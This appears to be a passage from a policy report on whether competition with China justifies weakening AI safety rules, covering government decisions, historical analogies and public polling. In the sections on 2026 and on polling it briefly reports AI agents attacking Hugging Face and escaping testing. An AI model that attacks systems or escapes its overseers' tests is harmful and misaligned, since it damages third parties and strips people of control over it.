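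Vice President Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He credited America's lead to its open regulatory environment and invited other countries to follow its model. He also said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He mentioned China mainly as a supplier to avoid, and DW reported his warning that partnerships with cheap authoritarian suppliers meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

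French President Emmanuel Macron agreed with Vance about cutting red tape but said that AI needed rules if people were to trust it. Sixty national governments, including China's, signed the summit's declaration, according to the Law Gazette, but the United States and Britain did not.

Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. It said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The minister Baroness Twycross (2025) gave the same explanation in a letter that July and noted that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK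 and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the defence think tank RUSI, was more sympathetic, suggesting that the refusal could show a willingness to defend what Bletchley had begun. Both readings may be partly right, since the government could have found the text weak on security and also welcomed the chance to please Washington. In any case, whether a country signs a declaration is a poor guide to its policy at home. China signed in Bletchley and Paris but not at the Seoul summit in between.

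### Britain's missing frontier bill

In Britain, Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that the planned bill would have made these companies submit their models to the government's institute for testing, and that fears of an American backlash had repeatedly delayed it. Anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers were trying to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*.

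Ministers put the bill off again, this time saying they wanted a broader law that also covered copyright, to be introduced some time after May 2026 (Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*).

Three days after Vance's speech, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he promised AI would end a decade of slow growth and told companies the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access". But he also called losing control of advanced AI potentially catastrophic and said businesses would only use technology they trusted.

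The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quoted Kyle saying that the institute's work "won't change". Ritchie and colleagues agree that its basic objectives stayed the same, and suggest that the government may have chosen the new name to match American language. The missing bill matters much more than the name, because without a law the institute can test only what companies choose to show it.

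### What other governments did

Some other allied governments also delayed or dropped rules. The table lists the main decisions and the reasons officials gave.

| Rule | Outcome | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's frontier AI bill | Delayed since 2024 | A broader bill would be better |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | No agreement in sight |
| EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Technical standards were late, and businesses needed simpler rules |
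| EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Kept, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | The most capable models pose systemic risks |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Lapsed in January 2025 | Parliament was suspended |
| Australia's mandatory guardrails | Abandoned in December 2025 | Existing laws could do most of the work |
| Japan's AI promotion law | Passed in 2025 without penalties | Japan lagged in developing and using AI |
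| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | The country needed both trust and a stronger industry |

The liability directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The delay to the high-risk rules came in the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's technology laws. It postpones duties for uses such as hiring software, but not those for general-purpose models.

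Canada's bill lapsed for reasons unrelated to AI, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament as he prepared to resign. The decision not to revive it is better evidence of the turn to growth. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister in May 2025, said Canada should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. He added that neither the United States nor China wanted to accept constraints, a version of the erosion premise that names two rivals.

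In 2024, Australia proposed ten guardrails, including testing and human oversight, for high-risk uses of AI and general-purpose models. Its Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, urged ministers to pause them in August 2025. The government then dropped them but announced an AI safety institute.

A group in Japan's ruling party drafted a binding law on frontier AI in early 2024, but Japan never enacted one. The law it passed instead calls for companies to cooperate with the government and lets officials investigate harm and give guidance.

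South Korea's law promotes the AI industry but also requires labels on AI-generated content and risk management for models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold California uses. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. A company might ignore such a small penalty, but the law shows that a country trying to catch up can still adopt safety requirements.

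### Which explanation fits

Competition with China explains little of this record. Officials outside the United States seldom said that a particular rule would help China win. In April 2025 the European Commission said in a plan, which Abiri cites, that it wanted the EU to become a global leader in AI, but that goal does not by itself show a fear of China. Kyle spoke in Munich of keeping the democratic world's leadership in AI, but he gave far more attention to Britain's slow growth.

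American pressure is a better explanation for Britain's change of course. Reports of the bill's delay mention it directly, and Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* notes that the media also linked the change to wanting to avoid American tariffs. The evidence comes largely from anonymous sources, and Downing Street's denial concerned only the Paris declaration.

American pressure is a weaker explanation for the EU's turn, given the timing and the choice of rules. On the day Vance spoke, the Commission adopted its plan to withdraw the liability directive, so his speech cannot have caused the withdrawal, although earlier pressure might have. Trump had complained in January about European fines on American companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the aim was competitiveness and denied yielding to American pressure.

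The EU kept the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies, and delayed those for high-risk uses, which burden many European businesses. This suggests that pleasing the US government was not its main aim. American pressure may still have affected how strictly the Commission enforces the law, but that is harder to observe.

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French developer Mistral, had called for a two-year pause. They got roughly that for high-risk uses but not for general-purpose models. Their lobbying probably mattered, but the late standards were also a problem, and a government with no interest in the AI race might have granted the same delay.

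Weak growth is the explanation that fits the most cases, including Britain, the EU, Australia and Japan. British ministers had promised the fastest sustained growth in the G7 while limiting both taxes and borrowing. Ritchie and colleagues think AI therefore appealed to them as one of the few remaining ways to improve public services. But weak growth cannot explain why governments dropped different rules. It also gives ministers a reason to listen to companies' complaints, and in Britain's case the most important companies are American. The explanations therefore overlap, and the public record does not show how much each contributed.

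### After the incidents of 2026

The EU is the clearest exception to a general retreat from safety. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is almost $2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. The timetable was set in 2024, so the new powers were not a response to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026.

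British politicians responded to the year's incidents. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. In November, another committee reported that AI agents' escapes from testing had damaged public trust. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to demand access to models or halt their deployment.

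Like the White House's Action Plan, the committee warned that distrust holds back AI adoption, so it expected safety rules to help growth. It cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. That figure covers the gains from adopting AI, not the effect of safety rules, so the committee's argument depends on how much adoption would suffer without the rules.

Ministers were slower to commit. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the UK government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go. Days later, AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that his plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty for developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

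A week after Narayan's speech, the government proposed an AI clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services. Smith feared the clause would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world and punish those that refused. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information after someone loses control of an AI agent, and says near misses would be reported voluntarily, if at all. Much will depend on the regulations ministers write after the consultation mentioned in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

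Prime Minister Andy Burnham used stronger language on November 30, warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" under which developers would report incidents and independent experts would check their work. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also announced a Cabinet committee on AI and £500 million for cyber defence, frontier model testing and other purposes. It asked AI companies to be transparent but did not promise a law requiring them to be.

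Burnham's preference for an international agreement makes sense for a country that depends on foreign models. The Trump administration had temporarily stopped testers outside the United States from examining such models, and the British institute regained access only that autumn, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British law could make testing a condition of sale, but if the United States forbade the tests again, Britain would have to waive its rule or do without the models.

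## Earlier uses of foreign rivalry against technology regulation

It may take years to learn whether any AI safety rule caused the United States to lose its lead. Historians already know the outcomes of some older disputes in which Americans made similar arguments about nuclear weapons, airliners, encryption software and social media. The main questions about each dispute are whether the rival was as strong as people claimed, whether the rule slowed American work, whether the rival gained, and whether the feared harm came about.

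### The missile gap

In early 1960, American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 launchers for intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had only four. The figures come from Parkinson and Potter in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history released in 2011. The Air Force made the worst error for later years, expecting 640 launchers by mid-1963, when the Soviet Union had 91. A defence secretary had also told Congress that Moscow might soon have three missiles for every American one.

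Later in 1961, with better intelligence, the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. Their estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department has published, records that the Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the real gap favoured the United States. They blame the mistake on Soviet secrecy, deceptive Soviet announcements, limited intelligence and biased analysis.

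People used the missile gap to argue for more weapons, not against regulation. The episode also does not show that Washington overestimates China today, because American officials can test DeepSeek's models themselves, whereas in February 1960 the CIA had not identified a single Soviet launch site.

### The test ban of 1963

Fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear explosions, had worried the public since an American test series in 1954. Officials at first opposed a test ban because they thought the need for more advanced weapons far outweighed any immediate danger to health, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control*.

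Opponents of a nuclear test ban soon had good evidence that a pause could be risky. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so the next day. Within 60 days it had set off 30 explosions in the atmosphere, with more total force than all previous tests. The United States responded within two weeks with small underground tests but was not ready for a full series until the following spring. The Soviet Union was not breaking an agreement, because the formal pause had already lapsed, but it had evidently used the pause to prepare.

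The treaty that reached the Senate in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, testified that there was a good chance the Soviet Union had gained a "decisive lead" from its recent tests. He thought Moscow now wanted a ban to stop America from learning the same things. Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that someone would break the treaty "to our disadvantage", as Time's *Defense* reported. General Thomas Power, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, doubted the country could keep its superiority under the treaty.

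Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used the competition argument in favour of the treaty. He argued that the Soviet Union was ahead only in bombs of tens of megatons, and that a ban would prolong the American lead by slowing Soviet progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963) also reports testimony by Herbert York, a former head of research at the Pentagon, that a Soviet attack could have killed some millions of Americans in the early 1950s but perhaps 100 million by the mid-1960s. The country had become much less safe over those years even though it had kept its lead.

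One senator told colleagues that every witness before the committee except Teller believed the United States had nuclear superiority, according to *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a record of the Senate debate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on four conditions: continued underground testing, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better detection of Soviet tests. The administration agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

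The treaty hardly slowed American testing. *United States Nuclear Tests* (Norris and Cochran, 1994) lists 331 American tests before the signing and 720 between the signing and the end of 1992, or about 18 a year before the treaty and 24 a year after it. The treaty did prevent both American and Soviet scientists from doing some experiments, such as full tests of how a warhead withstands a blast in the air. Each country's tests after 1963 released roughly 38 megatons in total. Burr and Montford (2003), who edited a collection of declassified records on the treaty, conclude that it made underground tests routine and helped weapons development continue on both sides.

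Some opponents never accepted that the treaty had been harmless. Ten years later, *Moscow Test Ban Treaty*, by the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, quoted a senator who believed it had worked to the Russians' "tremendous advantage". *Time* cited American intelligence sources who reported that a later Soviet test might have been a breakthrough in missile defence. But the Soviet Union never built what Teller feared most, a shield that would have let it win a nuclear war, and in 1972 the two countries agreed to limit such defences.

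The treaty did reduce fallout. Japan's Ministry of the Environment reports that fallout peaked in 1963, and radioactive caesium in people's diets peaked a year later and had dropped sharply by 1967. The National Security Archive notes that some underground tests still leaked radioactive material across borders.

Unlike a domestic AI law, the test ban also bound the rival, so it offers little evidence about the erosion premise. It is better evidence on whether a light rule leads to a stricter one. By ending the tests that frightened people most, the treaty reduced the pressure for a complete ban, and governments made little serious effort to agree on one for the next 14 years. Critics who accept that SB 53 imposes a light burden but fear that stricter rules may follow should find this somewhat reassuring.

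### The supersonic airliner

Foreign countries were ahead of the United States in supersonic airliners. Britain and France had already agreed to build Concorde when President Kennedy announced an American programme in June 1963. He acknowledged that European competition had spurred his decision, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. *Advice and Dissent* recounts that the programme's supporters feared Soviet or Anglo-French domination of the market would damage American prestige, the balance of payments and one of the country's strongest industries.

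By early 1971, Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 had both been flying for more than a year, and the United States had not flown a prototype of its own supersonic airliner. The House nevertheless voted 215 to 204 on March 18 to end funding for the project, and six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring it. Senator Barry Goldwater predicted that the United States would lose its world lead in making airframes within ten years, according to American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde*. Time's *Aerospace* said that foreign competition might force a later Congress to revive the project.

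Although Congress was refusing a subsidy rather than imposing a safety rule, the case is a strong test of the prize premise because the decision ended the American project and left the market to foreign rivals. They gained very little. Neither Concorde nor the Tu-144 was a commercial success. Concorde needed two expensive rounds of design changes, and in 1973 Pan Am and TWA, two of the largest American airlines, dropped their options to buy it.

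American Heritage concludes that Goldwater was wrong. American manufacturers still led the world ten years later, and a European company eventually caught up with Boeing with ordinary subsonic airliners.

The decision did cause harm at home. HistoryLink reports that airlines had ordered 122 of the American planes and that the end of the project triggered 7,500 layoffs. *The Space Shuttle Decision* also attributes Boeing's layoffs to a cyclical downturn in civil aviation. Saving jobs was a better argument for senators to vote for the plane than keeping America ahead.

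### Export limits on encryption

In the 1990s, the warning about foreign rivals was much better founded. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but companies needed government permission to sell strong encryption products abroad. Officials said the controls were necessary for national security, foreign policy and law enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

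The export limits also affected what Americans could buy, because most companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and export versions of a product. The Clinton administration used this reluctance to influence the domestic market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. It made exports easier for products with "key recovery", which gives someone other than the user a way to unlock the data. Many businesses saw that key recovery could help when keys were lost, but they did not want the government to drive its development. The drag premise was true in this case because the controls gave companies a reason to hold back their best products even at home.

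Companies complained that export controls on encryption drove away customers without keeping the technology out of foreign hands. Walker (1994), testifying for the industry, said there was "clear evidence" that similar foreign products were available, and that other governments had not imposed similar controls. He overstated the second point, since the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that many advanced countries controlled encryption exports, though their controls may have been looser.

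The best evidence for the industry's case came from the government. In July 1995, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) completed a joint study of the market. They released a declassified version the following January, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Presidential Review Directives*. The study found foreign products that could affect American competitiveness. It also found that the controls "may have discouraged" American companies from improving their software to meet foreign demand, according to Banisar's *Commerce Report on Crypto Availability* (1996). The wording is cautious, but the NSA intercepts foreign communications and had good reason to defend the controls, so its admission deserves more weight than the same claim from a software company.

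The National Research Council's committee, whose 16 members included a former deputy director of the NSA, reached a similar conclusion in 1996. Tech Monitor reported the committee's warning that overly strict controls threatened the American lead, because foreign competitors would meet the demand that American companies could not. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* put forecast losses at up to $60 billion in sales by the end of the decade.

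Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of US Export Regulations*, found that encryption development outside the United States was spreading to more countries and growing quickly in products for email and private networks. This does not show how many sales American companies lost, and the growth of the internet would have led to some of these products anyway. But besides showing the commercial cost of the controls, the finding weakened the case for them, because a foreign buyer who could get strong encryption elsewhere was no easier to spy on after an American company refused the sale.

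The government relaxed the limits in stages. In late 1996 the president moved non-military encryption from the weapons export rules to the Commerce Department's, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the remaining limits on ordinary commercial products. American companies kept their lead in software, but that doesn't settle whether the government relaxed the controls just in time, as opponents of the controls can argue, or whether the danger was never as great as opponents claimed, as defenders can argue.

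The software industry's warning about limits on encryption was persuasive because foreign buyers had a substitute and the limits made the American product less attractive. Publishing a safety framework does not make a chatbot less useful to foreign customers. A rule that led American developers to stop releasing open models, as Representative Lofgren feared SB 1047 would, comes closer to the encryption case. The nearest parallel is the dispute over chip exports, in which Nvidia argues much as the software companies did, although a foreign company can write an encryption program far more easily than it can build an advanced chip factory.

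### Breaking up Facebook

In April 2018, a photographer captured the notes that Mark Zuckerberg had brought to a congressional hearing about Facebook. If asked about breaking up the company, he was prepared to say that American technology companies were a "key asset for America" and that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018). The prepared answer did not include which Chinese companies would gain, or how.

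Over the next four years, members of Congress proposed several bills to restrain the largest platforms, but the main ones did not become law. Facebook was not broken up, so the prediction cannot be checked. The Chinese-owned app TikTok still won a large American audience in those years, which shows that keeping Facebook whole was not enough to keep out a Chinese competitor. A divided Facebook might have competed with TikTok less effectively, or its parts might have responded faster.

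### What five cases can support

| Case | Was the rival as strong as claimed? | Did the rule slow American work? | Did the rival gain? | Did the feared harm occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | No, 4 launchers instead of 140 to 200 | There was no rule | Does not apply | No |
| Test ban, 1963 | No, ahead only in the largest bombs | Very little | No clear gain | No |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Yes, its planes were already flying | Yes, the project ended | Very little | Jobs were lost, but not American leadership |
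| Encryption exports, 1990s | Largely, since foreign products were available and spreading | Yes, by discouraging better products | Probably, by an unknown amount | No, but the government relaxed the limits |
| Platform bills, 2018–22 | Unclear | No major bill passed | Untested | Untested |

Only the test ban and the airliner allow a direct check of the argument, because in both cases its supporters lost and the country took the step they had warned against. They were wrong about the national harm both times. But even if half of all such warnings came true, two picked at random would both be false a quarter of the time.

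These cases are also a biased sample, because they are well known, and people remember a false alarm as dramatic as the missile gap better than a small industry that lost its customers. When a warning persuades legislators to drop a rule, nobody learns whether the warning was right. The less famous satellite export rules of 1998 support the competition argument, since they led foreign manufacturers to do without American parts. Like the encryption limits, they restricted what American companies could sell abroad. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to take the competition argument more seriously when a rule restricts exports than when it requires safety tests at home.

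The foreign rivalry argument failed for a different reason in each case. The nuclear test ban barely slowed American weapons work, and supersonic travel was not worth leading in. A legislator who knows this history still has to find out whether a particular AI rule would slow American development and how much the lead in AI is worth.

AI may also differ from these technologies because it could help design its successors, which Concorde could not do. If an early advantage in AI compounds, as Anthropic argues, a short delay could matter more than the loss of a whole aircraft programme. If AI leads erode as quickly as Arbel and Tokson think, a delay would be easier to recover from. The loss of control over AI that Rendall and his co-authors fear has no counterpart in airliners or encryption.

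## What the public thinks about safety and competition with China

Voters do not need to know how AI works to say whether losing the lead to China would be worse than the accidents a safety rule might prevent, since that is partly a question of values. Pollsters have asked Americans versions of this question since at least 2024. Most respondents prefer caution to speed, even when the question mentions China, but the size of the majority depends on the wording.

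### Slowing down while staying faster than China

CBS News and the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults from September 16 to 18, 2026, a few days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Yet the most common view was that development should slow down, though very few wanted to stop it completely. More people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it.

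Taken literally, these answers are hard to reconcile. If both countries are advancing at the same speed and only the United States slows down, it will be advancing more slowly than China. But some respondents may have taken "faster than China" to mean "ahead of China". By the earlier calculation, the United States could slow down by 10 percent and stay ahead for more than six years. Others may have hoped that China would slow down too. Or they may have wanted more care with some kinds of AI but full speed in medicine, where most respondents thought AI could lead to breakthroughs.

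The two majorities also don't have to be the same people. If 60 percent of a sample held each view, as few as 20 percent might hold both. People who answer questions one at a time don't have to reconcile their answers, so voters can ask for both lower taxes and better public services in the same interview.

### How highly people rate the lead

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, asking them to rate the importance of several goals separately. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Nearly as many said the same of protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

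Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) gives a similar result from a June survey of 3,488 adults. Forty-three percent thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34 percent thought it was somewhat important, and 22 percent thought it was not too important or not important at all. Most Americans accept some version of the prize premise, though fewer than half feel strongly about it. These ratings don't measure what respondents would give up for AI leadership, because they can call every goal very important.

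Pew also asked which country was more advanced. Thirty-six percent said China and 12 percent the United States, while 18 percent thought they were about equal and 33 percent were not sure. CAISI's tests had found the reverse two months earlier. Kimi K3 cannot explain the answers, because Moonshot released it in July, after the survey. Some respondents may have been thinking of something other than models, such as factory robots, which China installs in far greater numbers than the United States.

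President Trump argues that rules would endanger America's lead over China, but only one in eight Americans believes that lead exists. It is hard to say how this mistake affects opinion. Someone who thinks China is ahead may want the US to move faster, or may feel that it has no lead to lose.

The polls agree closely on the speed of AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. Seven months earlier, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 percent thought AI was moving too fast, 19 percent were content with the pace, 2 percent wanted more speed and 16 percent were not sure. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between the two surveys. Since the results barely changed, the attack does not seem to have raised the number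 of worried people much, although it may have made some of them more worried.

### Choosing between care and speed

Support for caution is highest when respondents have to choose between caution and speed. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports an Axios Harris poll in which 77 percent wanted businesses to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23 percent preferred speed despite the risk of mistakes. The choice did not involve any foreign rival.

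Fox News surveyed 1,001 registered voters from December 12 to 15, 2025. About 8 in 10 chose a careful approach to manage potential risks to the United States, and 2 in 10 chose rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The split was almost the same in the Harris poll, which didn't mention China. This suggests that merely mentioning China changes few minds, but the comparison is rough because the Harris question also mentioned a drawback of moving fast, while the Fox question gave a benefit for each option.

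The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for what it calls "a more cautious path", asked a similar question of 1,040 Americans in June 2024. TIME reported that 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". The institute described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against America. Respondents could therefore choose caution because they feared China, so the poll provides little evidence of how people would trade safety against a lead over China.

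The institute's wording favoured its cause, but its result was close to that of a Fox poll that a Democratic and a Republican firm ran together, so the sponsor's views can't fully explain it. The institute has continued to poll, and its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) does set out the opposing argument that premature rules would "cede strategic ground to China".

The polling firm Change Research came closest to testing the balance premise. From April 3 to 7, 2026, it asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose stricter rules even if these might let China take the lead. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it on those terms. In March 2025, the firm had found majorities both for stricter rules that made American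 companies less competitive and for keeping America's lead. The CBS poll found a similar pair of answers.

The weak point of the Change Research question is that it presented losing the lead only as a possibility. Respondents who doubt that rules would have that effect can choose them without feeling that they are giving anything up. A harder version would state as fact that China will not slow down. The CBS reporter Jo Ling Kent did this when she asked Amodei whether slowing was a good idea "when China will not", according to CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 13, 2026* (2026).

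None of these questions specified how long caution would delay AI development. Fox's respondents did not learn whether it would take two weeks or two years. Pollsters could tell respondents that an audit law would delay American models by two weeks, out of a lead of about eight months, or that China might overtake America during the year or two Amodei proposes to gain. With that information, support for the audits might well rise, and support for the longer slowdown might fall. An 80 percent majority for care is compatible with both results, so neither the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act nor advocates of a pause can claim it as support for their particular measure.

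### Asking again after a warning about China

America's New Majority Project, which publishes polls with advice on how to use them politically, measured the effect of the China argument. In a survey published by mid-2024, it asked respondents whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or policies that allow it, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI.

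Support for rapid development rose from 19 to 33 percent, and support for limits fell from 66 to 50 percent. The argument evidently persuades some people. The project concluded that the threat can "soften" support for restrictions but that rapid development remains a minority position.

The true effect could be smaller, because everyone heard the warning and there was no randomised comparison group. People who hear a question again right after an argument can also guess which answer the pollster wants. A better test would randomly choose who hears the warning and ask each person only once. A third group could hear the reply, for example that the rule would cause a two-week delay, because voters in a real campaign hear both sides.

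Seventy-four percent of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, but only 33 percent wanted speed even after the warning. Many of those who distrusted the party must therefore still have preferred limits at home. They seem to accept much of the erosion premise, that China would not hold back, but reject the conclusion.

| What respondents had to do | Poll | For caution | For speed or competition |
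|---|---|---|---|
| Choose, with no rival mentioned | Axios Harris, 2025 | 77% | 23% |
| Choose between care and staying ahead of countries like China | Fox News, December 2025 | About 80% | About 20% |
| Choose between stricter rules and the lead | Change Research, April 2026 | Majority | Minority |
| Rate each goal separately | AP-NORC, September 2026 | About 80% (human control) | Slightly under 50% (competing with China) |
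| Choose before a warning about China | America's New Majority Project | 66% | 19% |
| Choose again after the warning | America's New Majority Project | 50% | 33% |

### Party and age

In Pew's June survey, 54 percent of Republicans thought a U.S. lead in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. Republicans also worry less about AI. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

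The same partisan gap appears on the risk of human extinction. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk, as did 33 percent of all adults, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Republicans and Democrats were closer in the earlier polls. In 2024, 75 percent of each party gave the same answer to the AI Policy Institute's question, and America's New Majority Project found that 66 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats favoured limits before its poll mentioned China. The issue may have become more partisan since Trump took it up, but the questions differ too much to be sure.

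Age divides people on the importance of American leadership in AI even more than party does. Pew found that 56 percent of people aged 65 and over considered it extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. The argument that a safety rule would help China will therefore appeal most to older Republicans. Even so, Fox found that majorities favored caution in every group it described, including Republicans and voters over 65.

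Sixty-seven percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but neither party has gained much of an advantage on the issue. About 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it.

### Who should make the rules

In a poll cited in Dorsey's Heritage Foundation article, 57 percent of Americans opposed adding preemption of state AI laws to the 2025 defence bill and 19 percent supported it. Dorsey names neither the pollster nor the sponsor, and she and Heritage were campaigning against preemption without federal standards. In the same poll, 90 percent put protecting children from chatbots ahead of "advancing and subsidizing the AI industry". Few people would choose subsidies for technology companies over children's safety, so this second result is hardly any evidence of views on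 preemption.

The first result may also make people seem more attached to state laws than they are. In the Fox poll, taken the same month Dorsey's article appeared, only 26 percent wanted state governments to oversee AI, while 24 percent chose Congress, 28 percent the technology industry and 11 percent the president. Someone who would rather have Congress write the rules could still object to a defence bill that blocked state laws and put nothing in their place.

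Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year before. That share is close to the 28 percent who would leave oversight to the industry.

Dorsey also cites a survey in which 81 percent said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its responsible use. This is weak evidence that safety rules would speed up adoption and so help America compete, because people are poor at predicting their own behaviour and many already use chatbots that they say they distrust. She uses other surveys to contrast Chinese enthusiasm for AI products with American doubts. Those surveys measured views on benefits and harms, so they cannot show whether Chinese people want their government to race or to regulate.

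### The midterm elections of 2026

AI was an issue in the November elections mainly because of data centres. In the CBS exit poll, data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). Large majorities opposed having one built in their community, and most voters thought AI would do more harm than good. Lau and colleagues report that in NBC's exit poll, more than half said AI and data centres together had strongly influenced their choice.

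Opposition to data centres is a poor measure of public views on frontier safety rules. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults that asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed data centres. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

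The researchers who ran that survey think the issue helped Democrats, because opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates even after accounting for party and ideology. The exit poll makes this less certain, because most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

The ballot measures are better evidence of what the public thinks about the race with China, because voters decided on an actual restriction. They approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 cases, including an outright construction ban in Ohio, although David Sacks had said in July that bans on data centres were how America would lose the race. The earlier estimate was that each doubling of computing power adds a little over three months of lead. On that estimate, losing a tenth of their computing power would shorten American developers'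 lead by about two weeks. The loss is probably smaller, since companies can build in other states.
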